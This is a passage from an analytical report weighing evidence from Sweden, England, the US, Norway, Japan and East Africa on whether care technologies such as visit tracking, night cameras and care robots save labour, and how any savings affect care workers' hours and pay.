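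Some councils have already made the change. Sheffield used to send each new client's care package to all its providers, and the quickest to respond won it. One commissioner recalled eight care workers turning up on the same street at once. The city is now divided into 16 areas, each with a single provider and 1,500 to 2,500 hours of care a week. Woods, Vickers and Kemp, in *Social Care Commissioning in Sheffield*, report that waiting lists have often fallen to fewer than six people, travel is much shorter, and people without a car can now do the job on foot.

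The evidence from Sheffield comes from interviews with two people who led the council's commissioning and one manager whose company won a contract, all of whom had reasons to think well of the new system. Nobody has published the miles travelled or hours worked there before and after the change, although both should show its effect clearly. Reorganising also took a good deal of work, since about 1,300 care workers and 2,500 clients moved to the new contracts in a single day.

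Other councils' results have the same limits. Gloucestershire buys blocks of care in small areas to reduce travel, and Gloucestershire County Council's *New approach to commissioning home care* credits this with expanding capacity. Dorset mapped its home care visits and used the map to match waiting clients with nearby providers. The average wait fell from 28 days to 4.5, according to Govlaunch's *Dorset Council, GB improves home care service efficiency*. This suggests that the council found spare capacity, but new workers could also have shortened the wait. Academic research on neighbourhood contracts is at an early stage, and Needham and Burn presented initial findings in Centre for Care's *Seminar* (2025).

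Reducing two-person visits may save as much labour as improving routes. McDermott found that 40–50% of the Bristol visits needed two workers, against 3% in Finland. If 45 of every 100 visits take two people, the service makes 145 individual trips. At the Finnish rate it would make 103, or 29% fewer, and workers would spend less time in homes as well as on the road. English clients may need more lifting than Finnish ones, so the full reduction is unlikely to be achievable. In Sheffield, a commissioner said that technology had let the council send one worker instead of two on some visits. The council told Woods and colleagues that this had not led to staff cuts.

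### Logging each visit

Time tracking requires care workers to record when they arrive and leave, usually by tapping a phone against a tag in the client's home or opening an app. The log can show which visits overrun and which rounds are impossible. It can also determine how much a provider is paid.

Townson describes a British tender, from Oldham Council, that pays £25 an hour for the exact minutes that electronic monitoring records. If a 30-minute visit takes 25 minutes, the council pays for 25. If it takes 35 for a good reason, the council does not automatically pay for the extra five. Moore and Hayes (2017), cited by Jordahl and colleagues, found that workers sometimes stayed longer than necessary so that they would be paid in full. A tool meant to save time can therefore lengthen visits, as well as reduce workers' income.

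In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires every state to log visits electronically for personal care funded by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. MACPAC, which advises Congress on Medicaid, sets out the reasons in *Electronic Visit Verification for Personal Care Services* (2019). Medicaid's spending on personal care rose from about $10.9 billion in 2012 to $13.3 billion in 2015, and 12% of the cases that state fraud units investigated in 2015 involved this kind of care. MACPAC adds that the systems can reveal gaps in care.

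The law requiring electronic visit verification was meant to stop payments for visits that never happened, not to save labour. The expected saving was small. *The Real Story Behind Electronic Visit Verification*, a blog post by Carr, a critic of the law, reports that the Congressional Budget Office forecast savings of $290 million over ten years, or $29 million a year. That is about 0.2% of what Medicaid spent on personal care in 2015.

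States that don't comply lose part of their federal funding, and some states offer agencies their own rewards. The Missouri Department of Mental Health's *Electronic Visit Verification* describes a bonus for agencies that submit verified records for at least 80% of services, worth 1% of their Medicaid payments for personal assistance. The bonus rewards complete records, regardless of what happens during the visits.

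Much less is known about workers' time. Disability groups, unions and clients feared that verification would reduce the time available for care, according to the University of California, San Francisco's *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification on Personal Care Services Workers and Consumers*. Iezzoni (2020) also interviewed disabled clients and paid workers about the systems. Interviews can identify problems but can't measure how many minutes workers gain or lose. The industry was still asking for lighter administrative requirements in May 2026, according to Michigan HomeCare & Hospice Association's *Medicaid and Electronic Visit Verification* (2026). In 2024 the federal health department's inspector general announced an evaluation of how complete the verification data are and how states use them (HHS OIG, *Use of Electronic Visit Verification Data for Medicaid Personal Care Services*).

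Logging in and out probably takes little time, but workers do it at every visit. If it took one minute per visit, an invented figure, a worker with ten clients would lose ten minutes a shift, about the most that better routes could save on the Norwegian shifts. *Technology and homecare in the UK* found in case studies of British providers that the tools sometimes created extra tasks and responsibilities, although policymakers and managers had expected them to improve efficiency.

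### What happened when Swedish municipalities started tracking

The only estimate here of how time tracking affects a whole service's costs comes from Sweden. Jordahl and colleagues emailed a survey to all 290 municipalities in November 2020. Of the 129 that replied, 94 had introduced time tracking in home care. The researchers asked managers whether following up on "time use", the share of working time that staff spend with clients, had changed quality and costs.

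Of the 58 managers who gave a view on how it had affected quality, 65% saw an improvement, almost all of them only "some improvement", 33% saw no change and 2% saw a deterioration. Of the 51 who gave a view on costs, 43% thought they were lower, 35% saw no difference and 22% thought they were higher.

Jordahl and colleagues then checked these impressions against official statistics, using the years in which 69 municipalities introduced time tracking and a comparison group of 27 that had not. Using staggered difference-in-differences, they compared the change in results in municipalities that adopted tracking in a given year with the change over the same period in municipalities without it. They averaged these comparisons over all the adoption years, assuming that both groups would have followed the same trend without time tracking.

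| Outcome | Average | Estimated effect of tracking | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers one client sees in two weeks | 14.5 | −0.002 | 0.537 |
| Clients who say staff treat them well | 76.8% | −1.96 points | 1.18 |
| Clients who say staff have enough time | 83.8% | −0.96 points | 1.24 |
| Cost per client, in logarithms | SEK 287,020 a year | +0.118 | 0.041 |

The effects on all three measures of quality are smaller than about twice their standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance, although the fall in good treatment is close to that threshold. The evidence that costs rose is stronger. The estimated increase of 0.118 in log costs is about 12.5%, which Jordahl and colleagues round to "about 10 percent", and the data are consistent with anything from 4% to 22%.

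Managers who believed that tracking had cut costs were probably wrong, at least on average. Jordahl and colleagues suggest that they may have been out of touch with daily operations, or inclined to think well of a system they had introduced. The managers may also have been answering a narrower question, because the survey covered the effects of analysing time use, whereas the estimates cover everything that followed the introduction of tracking, including the system's price and any other changes made at the same time.

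A higher cost per client may reflect more hours of care, as Jordahl and colleagues acknowledge, rather than wasted labour. Costs would rise, for example, if tracking showed that clients were getting less care than the municipality had approved and the municipality then provided the missing care. An hour of home care cost about SEK 340 in 2024, so a rise of 12.5% would pay for about two more hours a week per client. The client survey doesn't support this explanation, since slightly fewer clients said that staff had enough time, but that change is too uncertain to rule it out.

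Municipalities also chose when to adopt tracking. A municipality that was already struggling to control its home care spending had more reason to buy the system, and its costs might have kept rising without it. Controlling for population density, age, foreign background and employment doesn't remove this problem. The cost figures cover only 2014 to 2020, but some municipalities adopted tracking as early as 2000, so the data don't include their costs before adoption. The cost estimate uses 434 yearly observations, which over seven years amounts to 62 municipalities. Of these, 27 could be the comparison group, so the estimate may be based on only about 35 adopters.

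The study does not support the idea that time tracking reduces labour, because the cost increase means either that hours per client rose, and total hours with them, or that each hour became more expensive. Jordahl and colleagues leave open whether better management could have achieved more with the same data.

### Working to a target

Managers can turn visit logs into performance targets, and some Swedish municipalities set one for time use, the share of a shift spent with clients. The Swedish average is 58%, or 261 minutes of a 450-minute shift. A worker at that average needs 18 more minutes with clients to reach 62%. She could gain them through a better route, by skipping a team meeting or by staying longer at each visit, and the dashboard would show the same improvement in each case. In Moore and Hayes's interviews in England, electronic monitoring had displaced staff meetings and the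 sharing of good practice.

Swedish managers with a target for time use were no more likely than other managers to think that tracking had improved quality or reduced costs. Managers' opinions also did not vary with how often they reviewed the figures. In a 2023 meta-analysis cited by Jordahl and colleagues, Ravid and colleagues found that electronic monitoring at work in general increased stress and did not improve performance.

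Targets have gone furthest among people who are not employees. Dodworth and Falisse studied community health volunteers in Kenya and Burundi for *The Datafication of Community Health Work* (*Development and Change*, 2026). King's Global Affairs summarised their findings in *How Kenya and Burundi Turned Health Volunteers Into Data Workers* (2026).

In Isiolo County, northern Kenya, the American non-profit Living Goods gave every volunteer a smartphone with an app that tracked about 80 health ministry indicators. Volunteers spent around three days a week producing data, including the household visits it came from. One volunteer said that on some days the app required 15 visits and it was dark by the time the reports were finished. The median visit in Neno took 34 minutes, and at that length 15 visits would take eight and a half hours, not counting walking.

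Once a month, supervisors went through each volunteer's figures in front of the others. In 2022 one volunteer had visited all 68 of her households but recorded no pregnancies or newborns. She explained that the mothers had gone elsewhere to give birth, but the supervisors reprimanded her anyway. She could have improved her result only by finding pregnancies that may not have existed. Performance pay in both countries led to suspicions that volunteers were inflating their numbers, which would also make the figures a poor measure of how much work they did.

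The workload also grew for Burundi's volunteers, who report on paper. Those who head local associations spent a week every quarter compiling reports, or about 8% of the year. An app could cut that time sharply, as automatic reports did in the West Bank. But the ministry decides how many indicators to collect, and Kenya's volunteers, who had an app, were tracking 80 of them. Software makes each indicator easier to gather, and an official in Nairobi who asks for another does not have to make the extra visits.

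The pressure came mostly from governments. The county held the volunteers' contracts and could remove volunteers from its list. It dropped Living Goods' technology in early 2023, and the health ministry's own digital programme soon took over the work. Most volunteers nonetheless welcomed the schemes, which brought more regular payments and a record of their work. Some bought their own phones or register books to stay in the schemes.

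Dodworth and Falisse did not time the volunteers, and "three days a week" does not separate filling in the app from visiting families. If most of the extra time went on visits that households needed, the targets increased the health care provided by a workforce that cost very little. If it went on visits made only to be recorded on the phone, the volunteers worked longer without benefiting their neighbours.

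## Whether saved minutes become fewer staff or lower costs

Many Swedish managers believed that visit tracking had cut their costs, while official statistics suggested that costs had gone up. Managers notice the visits that staff no longer have to make, but the accounts also include the cost of whatever the service did with the saved time.

### Ten hours a night, saved and spent

In this invented example, a municipality has 40 clients who each get three visits a night, and each visit takes 20 minutes including the drive. The 120 visits add up to 40 hours of work, or four people working a ten-hour night without a break.

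The municipality installs cameras for 20 of these clients and replaces two of their three visits with two-minute checks on a screen. Workers make 40 fewer visits, which saves 800 minutes. The 40 camera checks take 80 minutes, and five false alarms a night each send someone out for 25 minutes. The net saving is 595 minutes, or about 10 hours:

Hours saved = (visits replaced × minutes per visit − camera checks × minutes per check − call-outs × minutes per call-out) ÷ 60

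Night work has fallen by a quarter. But a camera check takes only two minutes, so staff start checking the cameras twice as often. The municipality also offers night checks to 18 people who had not been receiving them, giving each one visit and four camera checks.

| Invented example, one night | Before cameras | Cameras for 20 clients | More checks and 18 new clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 40 | 40 | 58 |
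| Visits in person | 120 | 80 | 98 |
| Camera checks | 0 | 40 | 152 |
| Call-outs for false alarms | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total hours | 40.0 | 30.1 | 39.8 |
| Cost per year (SEK million) | 5.0 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Cost per client per year (SEK) | 124,000 | 102,000 | 97,000 |

The cost estimates are based on assumed prices of SEK 340 for an hour of work and SEK 1,500 a month to rent a camera, both close to the figures in the Swedish case study of night cameras.

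In the last column, staff work as many hours as they did at the start. The municipality spends 13% more because it now rents 38 cameras, but the cost per client is 22% lower and 18 more people are checked on at night. The result therefore looks like either a large gain in productivity or an increase in the cost of care, depending on whether one uses cost per client or total spending.

The example assumes five false alarms a night however often staff check, which favours the cameras. If false alarms rose in proportion to the number of checks, there would be 19 a night and the total would be about 46 hours, more than before the municipality bought any cameras.

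### A forecast of SEK 1.4 billion

*Ekonomirapporten, december 2018* (2018), an economic report from the association of Sweden's municipalities and regions, described a gap of SEK 43 billion between the sector's income and its costs by 2022. In *Välfärdsteknik i äldreomsorgen*, a study for the independent Swedish policy institute SNS, the economists Ellegård and Persson (2026) cite the report for a forecast that night cameras could save SEK 1.4 billion a year, mainly through less driving and shorter checks.

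Few people have a camera, which is a problem for the forecast. Nationwide, the number of home care clients with one grew from 382 in 2016 to only 4,382 in 2025. About 80% of municipalities offered night cameras by then, so the low number isn't due to lack of supply.

To save SEK 1.4 billion a year with 4,382 cameras, Sweden would have to save about SEK 320,000 per camera. In the two municipalities of the Swedish case study whose calculations were consistent, a camera saved SEK 107,000 and SEK 185,000 a year, and those estimates were probably too high. At these rates, Sweden would need about 7,600 to 13,100 users.

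*E-hälsa och välfärdsteknik i kommunerna 2026* (2026), the annual survey by the welfare board Socialstyrelsen, found more people with digital checks, GPS alarms and medicine dispensers than the year before, although many of the 255 municipalities that answered still reported few users. The board advises great caution with these counts because municipalities' reports often contain errors.

### What the municipal accounts show

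Ellegård and Persson tested whether municipalities that use a lot of welfare technology, the Nordic term for devices that support safety and independence at home, have spent less on home care. They looked at four tools: night cameras, GPS alarms, daytime video checks, and passive alarms such as a mat that signals when someone gets out of bed. Each municipality got up to six points for its use of these tools in 2023. Based on these points, 63 of the 282 municipalities were light users, 177 were medium users and 42 were heavy users.

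The threshold for heavy use was low. A municipality received the maximum score for night cameras if more than 3.2% of its home care clients over 80 had one. The heavy-using group averaged 5.9%.

Ellegård and Persson then compared how outcomes had changed in the three groups between 2016 and 2023. Comparing changes removes the effect of lasting differences between municipalities, such as long distances in rural ones. They adjusted for growth in the population, the number of people over 80, the number of home care clients and the local tax base, and compared municipalities only with others in the same region.

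Without these adjustments, home care costs per resident over 80 fell by about 4% after inflation among light and medium users and rose by nearly 3% among heavy users. The table gives the adjusted differences between heavy and light users.

| Change from 2016 to 2023, heavy users compared with light users | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Home care cost per resident over 80 | +2% | 3.9 |
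| Falls treated in hospital, with or without admission, per 100 residents over 80 | +0.48 | 0.25 |
| Falls leading to admission, per 100 residents over 80 | +0.32 | 0.16 |
| Share of elder care recipients who live in a care home | −1.8 points | 1.8 |
| Share of home care clients who feel safe | −1.4 points | 1.8 |

The cost estimate is consistent with anything from a 5% saving to a 10% increase. When Ellegård and Persson analysed the four tools separately, some estimates suggested lower costs and others higher. They see no sign that the technology saves money as municipalities use it today, but conclude that the data are too noisy to rule savings out.

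A rough calculation shows that a saving from night cameras would be hard to detect. An average heavy-using municipality has about 1,860 residents over 80 and spends SEK 79,000 on home care for each of them, or SEK 147 million a year. It has around 19 night cameras. If each camera saved SEK 107,000 to SEK 185,000 a year, and the municipality cut its spending by that amount, its home care costs would fall by 1.4 to 2.4%. With a standard error of 3.9%, the analysis could not distinguish a saving of that size from zero. The result is therefore evidence against large savings, such as 10%, but provides little evidence about the modest ones that cameras could plausibly have produced so far.

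The study's regressions adjust for growth in the number of home care clients, so a municipality that used its freed time to serve many new clients would appear to have low costs for the amount of care it gives, while one that used the time for extra checks on existing clients would not. Ellegård and Persson note that two of the three municipalities in Socialstyrelsen's case study said they checked by camera more often than they had visited. There is less evidence that heavy users took on more clients. Their number of home care clients over 80 grew by about 2% in the seven years, compared with 7% among light users, though their population over 80 also grew more slowly.

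Part of the saving could also lie outside the home care budget, which is only 35% of what Sweden spends on elder care. If a night camera lets someone put off moving to a care home, the care home saves money and the home care service keeps a client who needs a lot of help. In the analysis of night cameras alone, the share of elder care recipients living in care homes fell by 2.1 percentage points more in municipalities with high use, a statistically significant difference. That is about ten people in an average high-use municipality. Caring for them at home could well raise home care workers' total hours while reducing those of care home staff.

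Ellegård and Persson stress that their study can't establish cause and effect. Municipalities chose whether to buy the tools, and those that bought most are smaller and more rural, with older populations. Costs in the three groups began to diverge in 2019, and anything else that changed in the heavy-using group around then would look like an effect of the technology. Ellegård and Persson would like municipalities to introduce new tools one unit at a time, so that the units still waiting can serve as a comparison.

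### More registered falls

The clearest pattern in the Swedish data is that heavy users have seen a worse trend in falls. The difference is 0.48 falls per 100 residents over 80, about 5% of the usual rate. It narrowly misses conventional statistical significance, but it persisted in somewhat weaker form when Ellegård and Persson changed the index or the sample.

It is unclear whether more people are falling or the technology is detecting falls that would otherwise go unrecorded. Better detection is plausible because a fall alarm goes off by itself, and a camera may detect someone on the floor hours before the next visit. Staff who arrive soon after a fall also know what happened, so the hospital can code the injury as a fall instead of an injury of unknown cause.

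The pandemic provides some support for this. Many older people avoided hospitals and may have stayed indoors more, and hospital visits for falls dipped in municipalities with light and medium camera use, but not in those with heavy use. The dip was in minor falls, which a service could miss if it had cut back on care visits. Serious falls, which tend to be discovered sooner or later everywhere, did not dip. Municipalities with heavy use may also have handled the pandemic differently, which would produce the same pattern even if the cameras had no effect.

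The rise could also be real. Remote checks may have replaced too many visits, or frail people may be staying at home for longer. Some people may take more risks because they feel safer. A GPS alarm user in Lund told a local newspaper that the alarm had made going out easier, and that staff came to help after a fall.

The explanation affects how much labour is saved. A person needs an estimated 322 extra hours of home care in the year after a serious fall, according to a Socialstyrelsen report that Ellegård and Persson cite. In an average municipality with heavy camera use, a difference of 0.32 admissions per 100 residents over 80 means six more a year, or about 1,900 hours of extra care if all of them were serious. Nineteen cameras that each freed nine hours a month, the low end of the estimates for cameras, would save just over 2,000 hours, so the extra care would cancel almost all of the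 saving.

That is the pessimistic case, and Ellegård and Persson doubt that the technology explains the difference in admissions. Admissions for falls were declining everywhere, but the decline began later among the light users, so a comparison that starts in 2016 includes more of their decline. The difference shrank considerably when the researchers took the 2016 level into account. If the extra falls are mostly minor ones that used to go unnoticed, each requires a call-out and perhaps a trip to the hospital, but somebody should have been doing that work already.

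### Six municipalities in southern Norway

Since 2011, Norway's policy has aimed to lower health care costs by helping older people live at home instead of in institutions, according to *Co-creation in primary healthcare*. The national programme that supports municipalities in this work divides the benefits into better quality, saved time and avoided costs, according to the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Effects of Welfare Technology in Norway*. A municipality can report saved time and avoided costs every year without its recorded spending ever falling, because staff may use the saved time for other clients and an avoided cost is an estimate of what the municipality would otherwise have spent.

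*Independent aging* (Ramirez Lizardi, 2022), a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, looked for an effect on total spending from a programme in the Lister region. Farsund, Flekkefjord, Hægebostad, Kvinesdal, Lyngdal and Sirdal tried out safety technologies there as part of the national programme. *Effekt av Trygghetspakker* (Røhne, Svagård and Holmesland, 2016) describes the pilots.

The programme covered only six municipalities, all in one region, so there is no obvious place to compare them with. Ramirez Lizardi used the augmented synthetic control method, which weights the municipalities outside the programme so that their average follows the six as closely as possible in the years before it began. A statistical model then corrects for any remaining mismatch. The estimated effect is any gap that later opens between the six municipalities and this corrected average.

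Ramirez Lizardi found no evidence that the programme had affected spending on long-term care, deaths, or the use of specialist or municipal health services. The programme was meant to reduce the need for institutional care, so if it had worked, at least one of these should have changed. But these are small places, where a few residents with very expensive needs can shift the yearly total, so a modest saving could easily go undetected. The thesis has the same weakness as the Swedish study and a much smaller sample. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that welfare technology has greatly changed the cost of care in either country.

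### Japanese nursing homes took on more people

The largest estimate of care technology's effect on staffing comes from Japan and shows an increase. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) covers 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. Of these, 26% used at least one "care robot". The most common kind was a monitoring system that alerts staff when a resident has got out of bed or fallen, close to what Swedes call a passive alarm. Other devices help workers lift residents, help residents walk or bathe, or keep them company.

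Simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading, because the homes with robots would probably employ more people anyway. They were larger, more likely to have a human resources manager, and more likely to be raising wages to keep staff.

The researchers therefore used a natural experiment. From 2015, Japan's regional governments, the prefectures, could use central funds to subsidise care robots, typically paying half the price up to 100,000 yen (about US$1,000) for each. Some prefectures planned to subsidise many robots in 2017 and others none. If a prefecture's plan had nothing to do with how easily its nursing homes could hire, then any difference in staffing between generous and less generous prefectures should be the work of the robots. The subsidy plan serves as an "instrumental variable", something that affects staffing only by way of robot adoption. In its simplest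 form the calculation is:

Effect of having robots = difference in staffing due to subsidies ÷ difference in robot adoption due to subsidies

| Homes with robots compared with homes without | Ordinary regression | Using the subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Care workers | +4% | +28% |
| Nurses | +7% | +39% |
| All staff | +6% | +26% |
| Care workers on regular contracts | +3% | −8% |
| Care workers on non-regular contracts | +8% | about double |

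The growth was entirely in non-regular jobs, which are temporary or part-time and come with fewer benefits. The fall in regular care workers could easily be due to chance.

These are very large effects for devices that often cost a few thousand dollars, and they arise because the method scales up a small difference between prefectures. One planned robot per nursing home raised the chance that a home had any by 43 percentage points. The average prefecture in the sample planned 0.21 robots per home, so its subsidies led about nine homes in a hundred to adopt robots. Multiplying that share by the 28% gives a 2.5% difference in the number of care workers between a prefecture with average subsidies and one with none, which is one person in a home with 42 care workers. The method attributes this whole difference to the nine homes in a hundred that adopted robots because of the subsidy, which scales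 it up about elevenfold.

Any other difference between the prefectures is magnified in the same way. A prefecture that plans for many robots may also be doing more to recruit care workers, and if those efforts gave it a 1% advantage in hiring, they would add 11 points to the estimate. Eggleston and colleagues controlled for subsidies aimed at securing workers and for local wages, unemployment and population ageing, and found no significant differences between prefectures with and without robot subsidies. But Japan has only 47 prefectures, so such a test can miss differences that are small but still large enough to distort the estimate.

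Their explanation for the jump from 4% to 28% is that homes struggling to hire are more likely to buy robots, so a plain comparison makes the robots look less useful than they are. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the true figure is nearer to 4% or to 28%.

Eggleston and colleagues compare different homes in a single year because the survey can't follow a home from one year to the next. They write that their method suggests causal effects and that others should probe them further. Stanford's press article *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* puts the result more strongly. It incorrectly describes a comparison of staffing trends, which it says let the researchers "confidently isolate" what the technology caused.

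### More workers, perhaps not more hours

The Japanese survey counts people but has no data on their hours. If a home replaces one 40-hour care worker with two who each work 20 hours, its headcount rises by one but total hours stay the same. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on full-time-equivalent staffing may therefore be neutral.

The average home had about 29 regular and 12 non-regular care workers. If robots doubled the number of non-regular workers, all working half-time, and reduced the number of regular workers by 8%, the home would gain the equivalent of six full-time workers and lose a little over two. But the estimate for regular workers is imprecise, and the fall could be more than a quarter, in which case the home would lose more hours than it gained.

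The homes' income suggests that hours rose much less than headcount. The government sets the fees, and the homes that provide long-term custodial care were 97% full, so they could hardly earn more by admitting more people. Revenue growth was no higher in homes with robots. A home with flat income can't easily pay for 26% more staff unless the new staff work short hours. An earlier version of the paper, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021), also reported lower monthly wages for regular nurses in homes with robots, which would have paid for some of the additional staff. The 2026 article no longer presents the wage result among its main results.

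Still, the study is evidence against displacement. Japanese law requires one care worker or nurse for every three residents, and the homes in the sample had one for every 1.2 to 1.5. They could have used robots to cut staff without breaking the rule, but on average they did not. One reason may be that they were already short of people. About a third of managers said that keeping staff was a problem, and the estimates suggest that robots made managers much less likely to say so.

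*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) has better data on change over time, because the researchers surveyed the homes themselves in 2020 and 2022. Here too, homes that adopted more robots employed more people and kept them longer, especially non-regular care workers. But the difference in staffing was much smaller. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a think tank, the researchers report that a home with twice as many monitoring robots had about 3% more caregivers, or 1.2 more people. The 3% figure is easier to believe, though the two studies don't directly contradict each other, because doubling the number of devices is a different change from buying the first one.

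These results are correlations, and causation could run the other way. Homes with more monitoring robots also had more residents, more revenue and longer waiting lists. A popular home that is expanding will both buy equipment and hire people. If the robots did help it to expand, it used the time they freed to care for more residents, as the invented municipality did with its night cameras.

*Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), American technology think tank ITIF's summary of the research, also reports that the number of full-time care workers fell by 3% even though overall employment rose. This small fall matches the pattern of 2017, when all the growth was in flexible jobs. Both studies are compatible with a care home in which more people share roughly the same amount of work.

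Technology should save more labour in nursing homes than in community care. One monitoring system can cover several beds in a room, and a worker who gets an alarm walks down the corridor instead of driving for 20 minutes. A home with a fixed number of beds also has less scope to use saved time for new clients than a municipality with a waiting list for night checks. If staffing did not fall in the nursing homes, a fall in home care looks less likely. But the Japanese government was paying for the robots to relieve a shortage of workers, and a country that bought them to save money might have got a different result.

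### When staffing would fall

Labour falls when someone takes the freed hours out of the rota. In most community care, managers have little reason to, because they can always find another use for the time. A Swedish home care manager quoted by Ellegård and Persson said that nobody ends up idle or surplus, since "there are always things to do." The three municipalities with cameras and dispensers reported the same.

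This would change in a service that already meets all the demand for its care. Sweden is moving away from that position. A government agency has calculated that elder care would have to grow from 2.7% to 3.6% of national income by 2040 to maintain the current level of service. In most municipalities the number of residents over 80 grew by about 20% between 2016 and 2023. If demand for night checks in the invented municipality grew at that rate, the ten hours it saved would be gone in under eleven years, even if no one received more checks than before. The municipality would then need fewer staff than it would have without the cameras, but no fewer than it had at the start.

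England has plenty of unmet need for care, but a private provider can't send workers to clients whose care no one pays for. If a council replaces two paid visits with a camera and doesn't offer the provider a new client, the worker loses those paid hours the same week unless the provider has other visits to give her. It often will, because so many home care posts are vacant. In an area with few vacancies and a tight council budget, she would be worse off.

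A funder can also cut the budget first and leave the service to find the savings. In the invented example, a planner would calculate that each client with a camera needs one visit and two short checks, or 24 minutes a night instead of 60, which saves 12 hours across 20 clients. The true saving is about 10 hours, because the planner has forgotten the false alarms. Total hours would still fall, but staff would have to fit two hours of call-outs into time meant for other people's visits. Larger forecasting errors shift more of the cut onto clients and workers, and the forecast of SEK 1.4 billion suggests that such errors can be large. A cautious funder would wait for a few months of logged visits and call-outs before reducing the budget.

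Saved time also has to add up to whole shifts before a service can cut staff. The invented municipality needs four people for its 40 hours of night work and three for 30, so in principle it could cut one shift. But Swedish night staff often work in pairs, two to a car, and three people can't staff two cars, so the service will probably keep all four. Suppose a neighbouring municipality has also gone from 40 hours to 30. Together they need six people in three cars instead of eight in four, so they can cut two shifts a night, provided that longer drives don't use up the saved time. Ellegård and Persson cite an earlier Socialstyrelsen report on 12 municipalities in which cameras saved on staffing by removing routine visits with long journeys. Those are the visits whose removal is most likely to free a large block of one crew's night.

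Services often buy a tool without reorganising on this scale. In early 2026, nearly half of Swedish municipalities were testing or using AI in social care and municipal health care, but it had so far had little effect on how they organised their work, according to Socialstyrelsen's 2026 survey. The municipalities said they aimed to reduce paperwork so that staff could spend more time with clients.

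Staffing may fall without any dismissals. About 15% of care workers left the Japanese homes each year, so a service with the same turnover that stopped replacing leavers would shrink by more than a quarter in two years. A service with vacancies would lose its empty posts first, which would not change the number of people at work. Interviews with staff could easily miss this kind of displacement because no one is dismissed. It would show up in payroll records and contracted hours when these are compared with the number of clients and the care each receives.

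## Whether care workers gain in pay, hours or workload

Most community care services have kept their staff and spent the saved time on more care, but this doesn't show whether workers are better off. Saved time can lower the funder's bill, raise the provider's margin or give clients more care. Workers may also get some of the benefit, as an easier day, paid training or higher pay. Who benefits depends mostly on how the funder pays the employer and how the employer pays the worker, and little on the tool.

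### Ten minutes under six ways of paying

Suppose a tool lets an English care worker finish a 30-minute visit in 20 minutes with no loss of care. The council pays her employer £24 an hour, about the average fee according to the providers' trade body, the Homecare Association (2026). She earns £12.60 an hour, the median for care workers outside the public sector in December 2025. The last two rows of the table cover workers whose pay doesn't depend on hours.

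| How the worker earns | Her pay for the visit | Where the saving goes |
|---|---|---|
| Salary for the whole shift | £6.30, as before | Her manager decides: another client or a calmer round |
| Pay for the planned visit | £6.30, as before | She keeps the ten minutes |
| Pay by the minute, while the council pays for the planned visit | £4.20 | The employer keeps £2.10 |
| Pay by the minute, and the council pays by the minute too | £4.20 | The council keeps £4.00, and the employer's margin falls by £1.90 |
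| Fee per task | The same fee | She keeps the ten minutes |
| Flat stipend, or nothing | The same | She keeps the ten minutes, unless the programme adds a task |

Salaried workers can gain only as much of the saved time as their managers let them keep. In the three Swedish municipalities with night cameras and medicine dispensers, they usually kept little, because the time went to other clients.

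India's village health activists earn incentives for particular tasks, so a tool that shortens one of those tasks raises what they earn per hour. A digital record that carries no incentive lowers their hourly earnings, because it adds unpaid work. The health system could pay for each record, but that might tempt workers to inflate their figures, a suspicion that performance pay has already raised in Kenya and Burundi.

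A volunteer on a flat stipend gains time if a tool shortens her visits. In Neno district, Malawi, taking five minutes off each of a worker's 31 monthly visits would save her about two and a half hours a month, and her US$38 stipend would cover 15 hours of visits instead of nearly 18. She would lose some of that gain if she had to buy the phone or pay for the data.

Blondino, Knoepflmacher and colleagues (2024), in *The use and potential impact of digital health tools*, surveyed 1,141 community health workers in 28 countries, most of them in Kenya and the Philippines. The odds of using digital devices at work were about a third lower among those who named the cost of phones or phone service as a barrier. The question was about barriers facing people in their communities, so the result is only indirect evidence about the workers' own costs. The survey was online, so it missed many workers who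 can't afford internet access.

When an employer does gain, low fees and weak incentives to raise pay help explain why little of the gain reaches wages. The Homecare Association calculates that lawful home care in England costs at least £34.42 an hour, £10.42 more than the average fee. By that estimate, a tool that cut a provider's costs by 10% would close only a third of the gap. The association represents providers, so it has an interest in a high figure, but even a much smaller shortfall would absorb most of the savings that software has plausibly produced. According to the government's *Fair Pay Agreement process in adult social care impact assessment*, providers have limited incentives to raise pay, and councils are reluctant to raise fees because the money may not reach workers.

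### Pay by the minute in south-west England

Moore and Hayes (2017), in *Taking worker productivity to a new level?*, studied two neighbouring councils in south-west England in 2014 and 2015, when payment by the minute was being introduced there. They interviewed six council officers, senior managers or owners of three home care companies, and two representatives of the firm that supplied the monitoring system. They also drew on interviews at nine organisations that had signed a union charter on home care, including 11 interviews with care workers.

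The worker dialled a number from the client's telephone on arriving and again on leaving. A screen in the council's offices showed whether she was in the house and the running cost of the visit. One council still let companies pay for at least 30 minutes per visit and then to the nearest quarter of an hour. The other was moving from quarter-hour bands to exact minutes. Under the bands, a worker who stayed 23 minutes was paid for 30, and the extra seven minutes' pay helped to make up for the unpaid drive to the next house.

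Both councils reported savings, and one put them at 10% of its budget for buying adult social care. Part of the saving came from not paying for care that workers had not provided. A commissioning manager gave the example of clients who send the worker away because a daughter is visiting. The worker has still made the journey, and Moore and Hayes think she was probably not paid for it. The council's costs can therefore fall while the total hours of work, including travel, stay almost the same.

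The companies had little money to make up the difference. One council set a maximum fee of £14.20 an hour, which had to cover wages from £7.45 upwards, national insurance, pensions, managers, an office and the monitoring system. A competitor won a contract at £12.20. One company told the researchers that it could not pay staff for training time, so it paid for their travel to the course and gave them lunch.

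The care workers counted the hours they spent in uniform as working time, but monitoring left only about half of those hours eligible for pay on a typical day. One worker described being paid for five to eight hours of a 15-hour day. Another worker's colleague calculated that she had lost £50 a week.

The £50 figure is second-hand, and the study drew much more on councils and companies than on workers. But the mechanism is simple, so the direction of the effect is hard to doubt. Hayes and Moore's *Care in a Time of Austerity*, a companion study of home care workers, also found that monitoring reduced wages.

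### What has changed in Britain since

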